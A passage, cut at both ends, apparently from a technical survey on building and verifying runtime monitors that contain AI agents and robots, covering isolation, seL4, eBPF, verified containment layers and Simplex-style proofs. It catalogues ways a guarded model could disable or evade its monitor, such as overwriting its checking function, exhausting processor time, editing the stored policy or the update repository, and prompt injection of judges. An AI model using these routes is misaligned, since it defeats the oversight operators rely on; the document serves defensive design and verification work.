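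False interventions also matter, especially when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs contain an attack that Tether can trace. At the overall rates, Tether would block all 10 and stop about 465 harmless runs. The judge with the written policy would catch about 9 and stop about 346 harmless runs. In either case, more than 97% of interventions would be false. If each intervention asks a person for approval, that person will soon start approving them without reading. It is better for the monitor to block the action and let the agent try another way, and to involve a person only when the task cannot continue.

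The judge's main advantage is that it may notice a harmful edit that uses only permitted file operations, as in the earlier example of the payment program. The comparison does not test this advantage, because it includes only runs that Tether could trace.

**Injected text.** Sistla and colleagues cite several studies, including reports from the developers of language-model judges, that found these judges are still vulnerable to prompt injection by attackers who adapt their text. Their own comparison did not include attacks written to mislead the judge, so the 89.2% detection rate they measured may overstate how often the judge would catch an attacker who knows about it.

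Text cannot change Tether's labels, because they depend on system calls. But an attacker may be able to influence the settings. If someone sets a task's approved sites from its description, and that description comes from an outsider's bug report, the outsider can suggest a site. The settings must come from people the organisation trusts and stay fixed during the run.

A designer can run the fixed monitor on every command and use the judge only where content matters, such as edits to a payment module or its tests. If the judge with the written policy reviewed every command in the benchmark runs and could only add refusals, the two together would stop between 6.4% and 8.1% of the harmless runs, depending on how much their errors overlap. The judge would not raise the detection rate on attacks that Tether can trace. Limiting the judge to selected edits avoids most of the extra cost and false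 interventions, and still lets it check for attacks that Tether cannot trace.

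## Separating the monitor from the model and restricting its code

Tether's labels protect the confidential inventory only while the agent cannot edit the file that stores them. The warehouse robot's stopping rule fails if the model can keep the processor so busy that the brake command comes too late. A designer therefore has to find and block every route by which the guarded model could affect the monitor.

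### What the guarded model could affect

The table lists six routes. For each test, engineers replace the model with a hostile program that has the same access, because a trained model might never try these routes.

| What the model could affect | Example | Separation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Code written by the agent replaces the monitor's checking function | Memory that the processor reserves for the monitor, and limits on what each device can access | Try to write to the monitor's memory from the processor and through each device. Every attempt must fail |
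| Processor time | The agent starts thousands of processes | A processor core or fixed time slices reserved for the monitor | Overload everything the two share and compare the monitor's slowest response with its deadline |
| Inputs | The model's computer sends false scanner readings, or the agent changes a request after the check | A scanner wired directly to the monitor, and a monitor that carries out its own copy of each request | Send forged readings and alter checked requests. Neither may have any effect |
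| Stored policy | The agent adds a site to the approved list | Storage that the model cannot write to, and a policy signed by the operator | Try to change the policy from the model's account, then start the monitor with an altered copy. Both must fail |
| Power | The motors draw so much current that the monitor's computer restarts | A separate supply for the monitor, and brakes that engage when power fails | Stall the motors at full power while measuring the monitor's supply, then cut that supply and measure the stopping distance |
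| Update path | The agent changes the repository from which engineers build the monitor | A separate repository, and a signing key that only people hold | Offer an unsigned update and an outdated signed one. The monitor must reject both |

A robot can physically interfere with its monitor by lifting a bin in front of its own scanner, so the monitor should treat a blocked view as an obstacle. When the model is a coding agent, designers can easily overlook the monitor's update path, because changing repositories is part of the agent's normal work.

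Like the penetration exercises that Anderson discounted, these tests cannot prove isolation. The designer also needs a complete list of the connections between the monitor and the model, and a reason each one is safe. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that isolation they had assumed around models under evaluation had failed.

### Five places to run the monitor

| Place | What the separation adds | What the trusted computing base contains besides the monitor |
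|---|---|---|
| Library in the model's process | Nothing against other code in that process | The agent program, every package it loads, any code the model can run there, and the operating system |
| Separate process | The model's process cannot write to the monitor's memory | The operating-system kernel, the account settings and the code that passes requests |
| Operating-system kernel | The monitor can check operations by any program, however the agent started it | The same kernel, plus whatever loads, checks and compiles the monitor's program |
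| Separation kernel | The model's whole operating system falls outside the trusted computing base | A much smaller kernel, its configuration and start-up code, and the shared hardware |
| Separate computer | The two sides share no processor or memory | The second computer's hardware and software, the link, and the device that carries out approved commands |

Many commercial tools for controlling agents are libraries. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) point out in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* that code running in a Python process can replace a checking function in the same process. The agent can also bypass the check. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentSight* that a single shell command escapes monitoring inside the agent's program. Their tool watches from the operating system kernel and slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average, but it does not block anything.

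Moving the check to another process is not enough if the agent decides when to call it. Dobrin and Chmiel give the example of Microsoft's Authorization Fabric, a published design in which a separate service decides whether an action is allowed. The agent's own software sends the request and is trusted to obey its decision, so the design lacks complete mediation.

A monitor inside the Linux kernel is stronger than one in a separate process because programs have to go through the kernel to open files or use the network. It is no safer against an attacker who takes over the kernel, since both monitors depend on it. A memory error in a monitor inside the kernel can also damage the kernel itself, so Linux restricts the code it accepts there.

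A separate computer works well for the robot because a small safety controller can sit between the model's computer and the motors. For the coding agent, a second computer could check network traffic but would not see which local files the agent had copied, so it would have to refuse uploads that Tether could recognise as harmless.

### What the seL4 proofs cover and leave out

A separation kernel divides one computer into partitions that can communicate only through channels the designer sets up in advance. The best-known example with a full proof is seL4, a general-purpose kernel that its developers extended for this use. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), they added a fixed schedule for the partitions and proved that 8,830 lines of C code enforce limits on information flow. The proof has 27,756 lines and took about 51 person-months.

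The seL4 project describes four kinds of proof:

- **Functional correctness.** The C code does what the specification describes and nothing more.
- **Binary correctness.** The compiled machine code behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- **Security.** A program cannot change another's data without permission, block its access to resources or learn its data.
- **Initialisation.** A verified program sets up the partitions at start-up according to a written description.

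All of this depends on the permissions the designer chooses. If the designer gives the model's partition write access to the monitor's memory, seL4 will correctly allow the model to overwrite the monitor.

The proofs also rest on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*: the hardware works, about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and no device misuses direct memory access. Such access lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. The last assumption is a serious gap for the robot, because the graphics chip that runs the model normally has direct memory access. An IOMMU could limit the chip's access, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes one into account. The designer would have to verify the chip's driver or run the model on another computer.

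*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes another gap. seL4's information-flow proofs give each partition fixed time slices but do not cover timing channels, through which one program learns something from how long another's work takes. A coding agent might infer a secret this way. The robot's monitor has no secrets to protect, so the fixed slices matter more there than the possible leak.

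The strength of the proof also depends on the processor. In May 2026 the developers listed all four kinds of proof for one 32-bit ARM board, in a version without floating-point support. For Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a small computer with a graphics chip, they had proved functional correctness and were still working on integrity. For 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, which many servers use, they listed only functional correctness. The proofs for seL4's real-time extensions were unfinished.

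The project reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since it completed that proof in 2009. In the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. Designers should therefore concentrate testing on the parts the proofs don't cover.

### Restricted code in eBPF

eBPF is a system for loading small programs into the Linux kernel. The programs use a fixed instruction set, and before the kernel runs one, a checker has to establish that it accesses memory safely and is certain to finish. Linux calls this checker the verifier.

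The Linux documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes how the verifier checks a program in two stages. In the first, it traces the program's possible jumps and rejects loops, so that every run must end. Newer kernels also accept a loop if the verifier can establish a limit on it. In the second, the verifier follows each path through the program and records the range of values that every register could hold. It skips a path only if it has already accepted a more general case.

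Suppose a monitor counts refusals for each of 64 tasks. Each counter takes 8 bytes, so the array occupies bytes 0 to 511. The program reads the task number from a one-byte field in the agent's request. The table shows how the checker handles two versions of the program.

| Instruction | Version with a bounds check | Version without one |
|---|---|---|
| Read the task number | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 |
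| Stop if the number is above 63 | 0 to 63 on the path that continues | Not present |
| Multiply by 8 to find the position | 0 to 504 | 0 to 2,040 |
| Read 8 bytes from that position | Ends at byte 511 or earlier, so the checker accepts it | Could end at byte 2,047, so the checker rejects it |

The checker rejects the second version even if every real request would contain a small number, because it makes no assumptions about what the agent sends. The guarantee of memory safety therefore doesn't depend on the model, and the monitor's own guarantee shouldn't either.

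Because the checker tracks each range separately, it also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first piece has length n, and the second starts at byte n and has at most 800 − n bytes, so it always fits. The checker records 0 to 800 for the starting position and 0 to 800 for the length. It adds the upper limits, calculates that the write could reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program. The monitor's programmer then has to rewrite correct code in a form the checker accepts.

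*Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug in programs that the checker accepts. In one class, the program sends uninitialised memory out of the kernel, and in tests with short commands every message contained values that looked like kernel addresses. Passing the checker also does not establish that the monitor enforces the intended rule, which needs a separate proof.

### Faults in the checkers

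The checker is part of the trusted computing base, and it has had bugs. According to *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026), researchers have found errors in how it calculates ranges and used formal methods to fix them. Part of that calculation tracks whether each bit of a number is 0, 1 or unknown. Researchers had already proved the rules for adding and subtracting such numbers, and Linux 6.18 adopted a new rule for multiplying them. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a 2025 report that a test release of Linux 6.19 still produced inconsistent ranges.

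Cai and colleagues studied an extension called the eBPF Certificate Framework, which is meant to rescue safe programs like the one with the 800-byte buffer. When the standard checker cannot establish that a memory access is safe, it writes down a condition for the access to go wrong:

φ = P ∧ ¬C

P describes how the program reached this point, and C is the safety requirement. In the example, P limits n to between 0 and 800, and C requires n + (800 − n) ≤ 800. A separate program outside the kernel then looks for a proof that φ is impossible, and a small proof checker inside the kernel checks that proof, which has 33 steps in this example. The proof checker has to be trusted, but the program that found the proof does not.

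That proof checker had 13 faults. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, it accepted some proof steps without checking them, and some errors let it access memory outside its limits. Cai and colleagues showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program. These faults were in the extension, not in the standard checker that Linux uses by default.

Keel replaces the old checker. The researchers proved that it accepts a proof only if φ is impossible, that its C code makes no memory errors, and that its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size. On 1,891 test proofs, it accepted every one that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones it had refused, and ran 1.3 times faster overall. The researchers also tested Keel on 64 million automatically generated proofs. Keel still relies on the standard checker to write φ correctly, on the C compiler, and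 on a program that prints its verified code as C. If φ leaves out a way for the access to fail, Keel can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Even a perfect checker would leave most of the known eBPF vulnerabilities in place. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected vulnerabilities from Linux fixes, automated bug reports and public records. The largest group was in the runtime, where accepted programs use shared data and call kernel functions. Fewer were in the checker and the compiler.

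### WebAssembly and software fault isolation

Software fault isolation confines untrusted code to one part of a process's memory by restricting or rewriting its instructions. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) describes WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, as one of the most widely used forms of this technique. A WebAssembly program refers to memory by its position within the program's own block, and the runtime checks that the position is within the block's upper limit, so the program cannot address memory outside the block.

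Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) works directly on ARM64 machine code. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, describe how it gives each program a 4 GiB block of memory. A register that the program may not change holds the block's starting address. Before a typical memory access, the program must build the address in a second register, taking the upper half from the starting address and the lower half from its own calculation, so the result always points into the block. An access that starts at the block's last byte and runs past the end reaches unmapped memory, which stops the program.

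LFI's checker only has to compare each instruction with an approved list, so Sotoudeh and Yedidia could verify the list by brute force. They went through all 2³² possible instructions and tested every approved one against a formal model of the processor. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two versions and found no bugs, although earlier versions had approved instructions that changed registers in unexpected ways. The proof does not cover LFI's runtime, which handles requests to the outside.

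| | eBPF | WebAssembly | LFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside the permitted memory | The checker rejects the program before it runs | The runtime stops the program | The address lands inside the block, or the program stops |
| Certain to finish | Yes | No | No |
| Trusted parts | Checker, compiler and runtime | Interpreter or compiler, and runtime | Runtime, and a checker with a proof |

WebAssembly can run in an interpreter, which carries out instructions one at a time, or be compiled to run faster. According to *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025), WebAssembly's formal specification has helped researchers build verified interpreters, while verifying the compilers remains an open question. A small monitor may run fast enough in an interpreter.

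eBPF has an advantage for the monitor's own code because every accepted program finishes. WebAssembly and LFI need an external time limit and are more useful for confining programs that the agent writes.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel built a monitor for software agents that runs as a separate process, written in Rust. They require four properties of such a monitor:

1. It runs in its own process, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings or stored data.
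2. It sits on the only path between the agent and any action that matters.
3. It refuses an action if the monitor is unreachable or returns an invalid answer. The agent does not start without the monitor and halts if it loses it.
4. It records every allowed action in a log that outsiders can verify, signed with a private key that the operator holds and the monitor does not.

The first three properties prevent harm, while the fourth, the log, only helps people detect a compromised monitor afterwards. None of the four reserves processor time or power for the monitor. If an agent overloads the monitor, the third property causes an outage, which Dobrin and Chmiel leave the operator to handle.

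Only a small part of the system is machine-checked. A component called a circuit breaker stops sending requests to the monitor after repeated failures and tries again after a waiting period. Dobrin and Chmiel used Kani, a tool that checks Rust code for all possible inputs, to prove that the breaker never lets a request through when it should refuse. The function they checked has three states and two yes-or-no inputs, so an ordinary test also covers all 12 cases. A second tool, Z3, proved the refusal rule for a simplified model of the wider system. The code that evaluates the policy, signs permissions and maintains the log has tests but no proof.

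In the main test, the monitor guarded a program that improves itself by changing its own components. Dobrin and Chmiel designed their own adversary, an agent that repeatedly tried to rewrite the protected core, including the policy and the monitor. Of 1,000 attempted changes, the monitor refused all 704 that targeted the core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused another 300 changes, 91 of them harmless.

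These refusals are evidence that the monitor resists the kinds of attack the two researchers thought of. Both researchers work for ARYA Labs, which develops the monitor and the program it guarded. No outside team had yet attacked a live installation. The researchers also assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the process that stores the policy. An assessor would need to test that assumption separately, because it covers the stored-policy route in the first table.

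### ContractWarden

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor inside the Linux kernel, using eBPF programs that can block an operation before it happens. Before a task starts, a language model may suggest one of three settings for each listed file or folder, but a person makes the final choice. "Allow" adds no restriction, "deny" blocks access, and "no egress" lets a program read the file but then cuts that program off from the network.

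If the confidential inventory has the "no egress" setting, any program that reads it loses network access, and any file the program opens for writing passes the restriction on to later readers. The monitor checks each attempt to send, so the program cannot get around the restriction by using a connection that was already open. A gate holds each new task until its rules are in place and the monitor is ready.

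Cui and colleagues tested 19 properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. They chose the properties to match their own design. One test only confirms a known limit, that the monitor does not recognise a protected folder 32 levels above a file. On file-access benchmarks, the monitor added about 12 to 13% to the running time on a virtual machine and 36 to 62% on a faster physical one. They did not measure complete agent tasks.

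The guarantee covers only the listed files and the kinds of communication that the monitor supports. It assumes that the agent has no administrator rights and that the kernel is sound. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, states that eBPF does not provide an absolute security boundary, because the kernel, the checker and the program that loads the monitor must still be trusted.

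ContractWarden also has no list of approved destinations and no way for a task to regain network access. An agent whose language model runs on a remote server would therefore lose contact with the model as soon as the agent's own process read the inventory. The designer would have to run the model locally or keep restricted data out of the process that contacts the model.

### Timing and loss of the monitor

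The robot's stopping distance is correct only if braking starts within 0.2 seconds. If the monitor is 0.2 seconds late, the required clearance rises from 1.73 m to 2.42 m, and a robot that keeps only the smaller clearance could hit a person. The designer therefore needs the monitor's *worst-case running time*, an upper limit on how long its code can take on a particular processor. The slowest run in a test can underestimate this limit, because a rarer input or a less favourable state of the processor's memory might take longer.

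Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports verified time limits for seL4's operations on an ARM11 processor. A designer who uses another processor needs a new analysis. The eBPF checker establishes that a program will finish, but not that it will finish in time to brake.

Dobrin and Chmiel's measurements illustrate why typical speed is not enough. In a separate production test, at least 99% of their monitor's answers had met a limit of 10 milliseconds, but with 20 simultaneous requests, the slowest 1% took about half a second or more. A half-second delay hardly matters for a file upload but exceeds the robot's whole allowance.

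A watchdog is a separate timer that guards against the monitor stopping altogether. The monitor has to reset the timer after every completed check, and the watchdog applies the brakes if the reset does not come in time. If a different part of the program resets the timer, the watchdog will not detect that the checks have stopped. The model must have no way to reset the timer either.

The watchdog's waiting time adds to the stopping distance. If the watchdog acts 0.15 seconds after the last scanner reading that the monitor checked, and the brakes take up to another 0.1 seconds to engage, the robot needs 1.90 m of clearance instead of 1.73 m. The monitor must always use the larger figure because it could fail at any time.

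Refusing by default works well for file writes. If the monitor stops responding, the file stays unchanged and the agent can try again later. Some work may be left half finished, such as an edit that has changed only two of five files, but people can usually repair that.

When the monitor refuses a command to a moving robot, the robot has to brake. Its motor controller should treat each command as valid for only a short time and brake if no new approved command arrives before it expires. Brakes that need power to stay released will also engage if the power fails. Stopping is safe in a warehouse aisle, but not for a road vehicle on a railway crossing.

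A vehicle like that needs a fallback that works without the monitor. One could come from Black-Box Simplex, which always keeps a complete plan that the monitor has already approved. If the monitor sends each plan it approves to a separate controller, that controller can drive the vehicle off the crossing and stop it after the monitor fails. The plan would be based on old sensor readings, though, so the vehicle could still hit a person who stepped into the road after the last check.

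## Proving that the monitor does what it should

A proof that the warehouse robot's monitor prevents collisions has to connect the hazard with the machine code on the monitor's processor. The argument has four links:

- The rule prevents the hazard in a mathematical model of the world. In a model of the robot, the floor and the people, a robot that brakes whenever its clearance falls below the stopping distance never hits anyone.
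- The monitor's design follows the rule.
- The source code follows the design.
- The running program follows the source code.

Any link can fail while the others hold. The floor may be wetter than the model allows for, the design may use a speed reading from the previous cycle, the code may mix metres and centimetres, or the compiled program may round the required clearance down. For the coding agent, the model of the world describes files, programs and network connections, and the rule must keep the confidential inventory on the machine.

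### Refinement in containment verification

Moon and Varshney's containment verification treats the model as a procedure that may return any value of the action type, so the proof concerns only the containment layer, the software that turns actions into effects. They describe this layer with two state machines. The specification is small and records only what the policy mentions, while the design is more detailed and follows the real software's loop.

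Write M for the specification and I for the design. Each has its own version of the safety policy Π, which relates the state before a step, the action, the effect and the state afterwards. The design *refines* the specification if someone can define which of their states and effects correspond, so that three conditions hold:

- The two starting states correspond.
- Suppose states s_M and s_I correspond, and the design responds to action a with effect e_I and moves to s_I′. Then the specification can respond to the same action with a corresponding effect e_M and move to a state s_M′ that corresponds to s_I′.
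- For every such pair of steps, if Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′) holds, then Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′) holds.

The soundness theorem relies on these conditions. If the specification obeys Π_M for every sequence of actions, and the design refines the specification, every run of the design obeys Π_I at every step, whichever model supplies the actions.

Any run of the design starts in a state that corresponds to the specification's starting state. For each step of the run, the specification has a matching step with the same action, and the matching steps form a parallel run of the specification. The specification is safe for every sequence of actions, so the parallel run is safe, and by the last condition the design's run is safe too. The argument uses the model only as the source of the actions.

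### The induction for the file-reading policy

Moon and Varshney's policy for a file-reading agent has three clauses. Let the state contain a list of paths the agent has read, a list of tools it has called and a step counter n, with a limit of N steps. The state is safe if:

- every path on the first list is inside the workspace,
- every tool on the second list is an approved one, and
- n ≤ N.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the starting state is safe and that no step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. At the start, both lists are empty and n = 0, so all three clauses hold. Now suppose the state is safe and the model returns an arbitrary action.

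- If the action is to read path p, the layer performs the read and adds p to the list only if p is inside the workspace. The paths already on the list were inside it before, so the whole list still satisfies the clause.
- If the action is to call tool t, the same reasoning applies to the list of approved tools.
- If the action would advance the counter, the layer allows this only while n < N, so the new value n + 1 is at most N.
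- If the layer refuses the action, it emits no effect and the record does not change.

Suppose the workspace is /work/project and the model outputs a request for /home/alice/keys. The proof covers this request because the argument holds for any path p.

The full proof also needs facts about the design's bookkeeping, for example that the length of its history matches the step count. Together with the policy, these facts form an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

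The proof doesn't show that the clauses express what the designer meant. The formal version of the first clause uses a function called `StartsWith` to compare each path with the workspace folder. If the function compares only text, it accepts `/work/project-secrets/keys`, which is in a different folder, and `/work/project/../../home/alice/keys`, which leads out of the workspace. Dafny's built-in proof checker would still accept the proof, and the agent could read the keys. The designer has to convert each path to the file's real location before the check, or prove something about the code that does the conversion.

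These three clauses also would not protect the confidential inventory if upload were an approved tool. Protecting it would require a clause about labels like Tether's, which the method allows because Π can depend on the state.

### PocketFlow and the clause that was always true

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specification, the design and the proof, then used Dafny to check the proof. They ran this process four times across two agents built with PocketFlow, the file-reading agent and one that retrieves documents. Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the software's action loop. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

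Rechecking the layer after a change takes only seconds, but it is unclear how the method would handle a larger framework. PocketFlow's interface has four action types, and Moon and Varshney say that scaling to dozens has yet to be tested. The guarantee also covers only the Dafny source code. The only evidence that the compiled Python behaves the same way comes from tests with permitted and forbidden actions.

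A language model that can read the code may write a specification that merely describes the code, and any code satisfies a description of itself. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the step that writes the safety property. They also required each specification to pass three gates before the final proof:

- Dafny can read the files and finds no type errors.
- The proof fails if someone removes most of the invariant and empties the supporting proofs.
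- The proof fails if a language model inserts a plausible error into it.

Comparison runs of the process with the code visible tested the effect of hiding it. For the document agent, this produced a specification that passed all three gates but protected nothing important.

That agent's important action is reading a document, which it may do only if the document is on an approved list. The template for safety properties had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the language model could not see the code, it recorded each document as a tool call and required it to be on the approved list, so the clause "every recorded tool call is approved" covered documents. When the model could see the code, it distinguished documents from tool calls and left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step. The clause was then *vacuously true*, because the list was always empty and nothing could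 violate it.

The gates missed this because they tamper with the invariant and the supporting proofs, which still did real work elsewhere. They never test whether each safety clause has anything to apply to. In general, a clause has the form

for every x in L, P(x) holds,

and it is vacuous if L is empty in every state the system can reach. Moon and Varshney propose checking that each such list can be non-empty.

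A clause requiring P(x) for every recorded tool call x in L is vacuous if L is always empty. A reviewer can check for this by looking for a short run of the specification that adds an item to L. The reviewer can also replace P(x) with "false" and run the proof again. The altered clause can hold only if L is always empty, so the proof should fail. If it passes, the original clause is vacuous.

The reviewer should also list the real system's effects and look for the clause that restricts each one. For "read a document", the reviewer would find none. This check catches missing clauses as well as empty ones. For the version that records documents as tool calls, the reviewer has to confirm that the running software records them the same way.

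### Proofs about the agent and monitor together

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to give machine-checked definitions of an agent, a monitor and their combination. The agent follows a plan fixed before it reads any untrusted text, but its language model may obey instructions in that text and make extra tool calls. The monitor consists of a starting state, a function that allows or denies each request, and a function that updates the state after the agent reads something.

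Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn no more about the user's data from it than from the reference agent. An assistant that sends a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, since that is its job. It fails if an injected instruction makes it also send a password reset code.

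The main theorem splits the proof into a part about the agent and a part about the monitor. The first part must show that the agent differs from the reference only through a certain class of requests, and that it makes those requests only after reading untrusted text. The second must show that the monitor denies every request in that class from the first untrusted read onward, without changing its own state. The same proof about the monitor then works for every plan. A simple monitor that meets this requirement withdraws all the tools an injected instruction could call as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, and never restores them.

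The order in which an agent reads data and gives up tools matters. If it reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then gives up its tool for sending messages, an instruction injected through the email can make it send the secret while it still has the tool. Asking the user to approve "the next message" does not help, because the approval can apply to an injected message instead of the one the user intended. Approval of the exact text prevents that substitution, but an attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether the secret equals the approved text.

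These results depend on assumptions about the model that containment verification does not need. They hold only if the injected instruction is a single call and the model does not decide when to obey it based on a secret or the monitor's replies. They do not cover the coding agent if its model chooses each command as it goes, because it then has no fixed plan to compare with.

Dongol's basic attacker sees the content and order of messages, but the definition of a leak compares only runs that send the same number of messages between reads. If an injected instruction makes the agent send a message when a secret is 0 and nothing when it is 1, a real recipient could learn the secret, yet the agent would still count as secure against this attacker. Dongol describes this case and gives a definition that includes timing and catches it. A monitor that denies everything also passes, as it would under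 any safety rule.

### NASA's proof of the Simplex design

The policies for software agents leave out the physical world, but the robot's proof needs speeds, distances and time. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, prove the Simplex argument once for a general system. The researchers, who work at NASA, use a proof assistant called the Prototype Verification System and write the system as a *hybrid program*, which combines the discrete decisions of software with the continuous motion of a machine:

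((?M ; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M ; β))*

Here α is the untrusted controller, β is the fallback, and M is the condition under which α may drive. The symbol m(α) means that α runs with a check of M at least every τ seconds. The system chooses between α and β any number of times. If M holds, it runs α with these checks, and otherwise it runs β.

Let S be the safety requirement. The designer chooses a handover condition G, which describes states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, and then has to prove three things:

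- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- If the untrusted controller runs from a safe state with regular checks, S still holds afterwards, and so does M or G.
- If the fallback starts in a state where G holds, it keeps S true for as long as it runs.

The framework combines these into a proof that the whole system always satisfies S. The designer doesn't have to specify α. In the braking example, α may set any positive acceleration up to a limit A. That limit must come from the motors or from a device the model can't change, because otherwise the guarantee would depend on the model staying within it.

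Attempting a proof can also show a designer a requirement they had missed. Slagel and colleagues report that, while working on the proof for this example, they discovered the need to limit the time between the monitor's checks. The vehicle starts from rest, must stay within a distance L, and can brake as hard as it can accelerate. At full acceleration A, it needs half the distance to speed up and the other half to stop. It reaches the halfway point after √(L/A) seconds, so the monitor must check at least once in that time. With L = 4 m and A = 1 m/s², the limit is 2 seconds.

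Checking within the limit is not enough if the monitor waits until the vehicle is halfway to hand over. With a check every half second, it has to hand over once the vehicle has passed 1.125 m. A vehicle just short of that point may be moving at 1.5 m/s and, if it speeds up, could reach 2 m before the next check.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, extends the framework so that the untrusted controller can regain control, and applies it to three kinds of drone flight. In one, a fixed-wing aircraft flies freely inside a circle, and the fallback turns it back when it leaves. A warning ring surrounds the circle, and the aircraft must not cross the ring's outer edge. The proof requires the ring to be at least τ√(V_x² + V_y²) + 2R wide, where τ is the time between checks, V_x and V_y are the speed limits in the two directions, and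 R is the largest turning radius. With limits of 20 m/s, a turn rate of half a radian per second and a check every half second, the ring has to be about 127 m wide. Only 14 m of that allows for the time between checks, so checking more often would narrow the ring much less than a tighter turn would.

Both papers prove facts about equations and switching logic. An engineer still has to write the monitor's code and show that it follows them.

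### Checking the model of the world while the robot runs

A proof about a hybrid program applies to a real robot only if the robot behaves as the program describes. ModelPlex, a method from Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derives a runtime check of this condition from the proved model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes the derivation. The designer first proves

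A → [α*]S,

where A describes the permitted starting states and α is now one complete cycle of the model, including both the controller's decision and the physical motion. The formula means that S holds after any number of cycles. Let x be the state at one measurement and x⁺ the state at the next. The monitor needs to know whether some run of α leads from x to x⁺. ModelPlex turns this question into a formula in x and x⁺, and proves the conversion correct, so the monitor only has to insert the measured numbers.

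Suppose the minimum braking deceleration in the warehouse robot's model is 2 m/s². If the robot starts braking while moving at 2 m/s, its speed must be at most 1.8 m/s after 0.1 s. If the measured speed is 1.87 m/s and sensor error can't explain the difference, the measurement doesn't match any run of the model, so the proof no longer applies. The floor may be wet or the load too heavy.

According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), engineers use these monitors much like Simplex monitors, but ModelPlex generates them with a correctness proof and also has them check the physics. But this check detects a mismatch only after it occurs. The reading above implies a deceleration of about 1.3 m/s², so the robot needs 1.54 m instead of 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the mismatch is first detected during an emergency stop, the robot may need half a metre more than it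 has. Briefly testing the brakes at the entrance to each aisle would reveal the problem while the robot still has room to stop.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents software that turns a proved model into an executable controller with monitors. The software preserves the safety result despite three differences between the model and the real system. The model uses exact real numbers, while a processor rounds them. The model describes motion by differential equations, which real machines follow only approximately. And the model may permit a range of commands, such as any acceleration below a limit, while machine code has to send a specific one.

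Rounding alone can make a monitor unsafe even when its rule is correct. If the robot needs 1.73 m of clearance and the program calculates 1.72 m, the monitor may brake a centimetre late. A sound program rounds the required clearance up and the measured clearance down.

VeriPhy uses three proof tools, and an error in any of them could undermine the result. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how the team reduced this risk by building a verified proof checker that rechecks the proofs from one of the tools. They tried the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. According to Bohrer and colleagues, the remaining question is whether the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check during operation.

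### Letting a language model write the policy

Writing specifications takes expertise that many teams lack. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model do it. A user states a rule in ordinary language, such as "the agent may not email people outside the company". The language model writes a policy function in Python and a set of constraints on what must be true before and after the function runs. It can ask the user about ambiguities, and if nobody answers, it picks the most plausible reading itself. After automatic tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove

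{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold when policy p starts, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the language model revises its work and tries again.

A successful proof shows that the policy and the constraints agree. Since a language model wrote both from the same request, both can contain the same mistake. If the model interpreted "email" as excluding calendar invitations, the policy would let invitations through, the constraints would not mention them, and the proof in Nagini would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of the verification depends on the user confirming that the constraints express the intended rule.

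For each decision, the monitor also needs a language model to extract the policy function's arguments, such as a list of recipients, from the agent's text. In one example in the instructions to the policy writer, the text gives one recipient's address and only the other's name, but the extracted list contains both addresses. If the model fills in a company address for someone whose real address is outside the company, the verified policy approves the email. An isolated monitor would have to read the addresses from the request that the mail program is about to carry out.

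VeriGuard stopped every attack in a benchmark of attacks on agents, with each of the four language models tested. A language model that judged each action directly stopped attacks equally well, but agents completed only 40% to 68% of their tasks with it, compared with 57% to 85% with VeriGuard. Formal verification contributed little to these results, because the attack success rate had already fallen to zero before the researchers added it. It could still matter for inputs outside the benchmark.

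The table shows how far each method takes the argument from hazard to running program.

| Method | Rule prevents the hazard in a model | Design follows the rule | Source code follows the design | Running program follows the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | No, the designer supplies the policy | Proved | Proved | Tested only |
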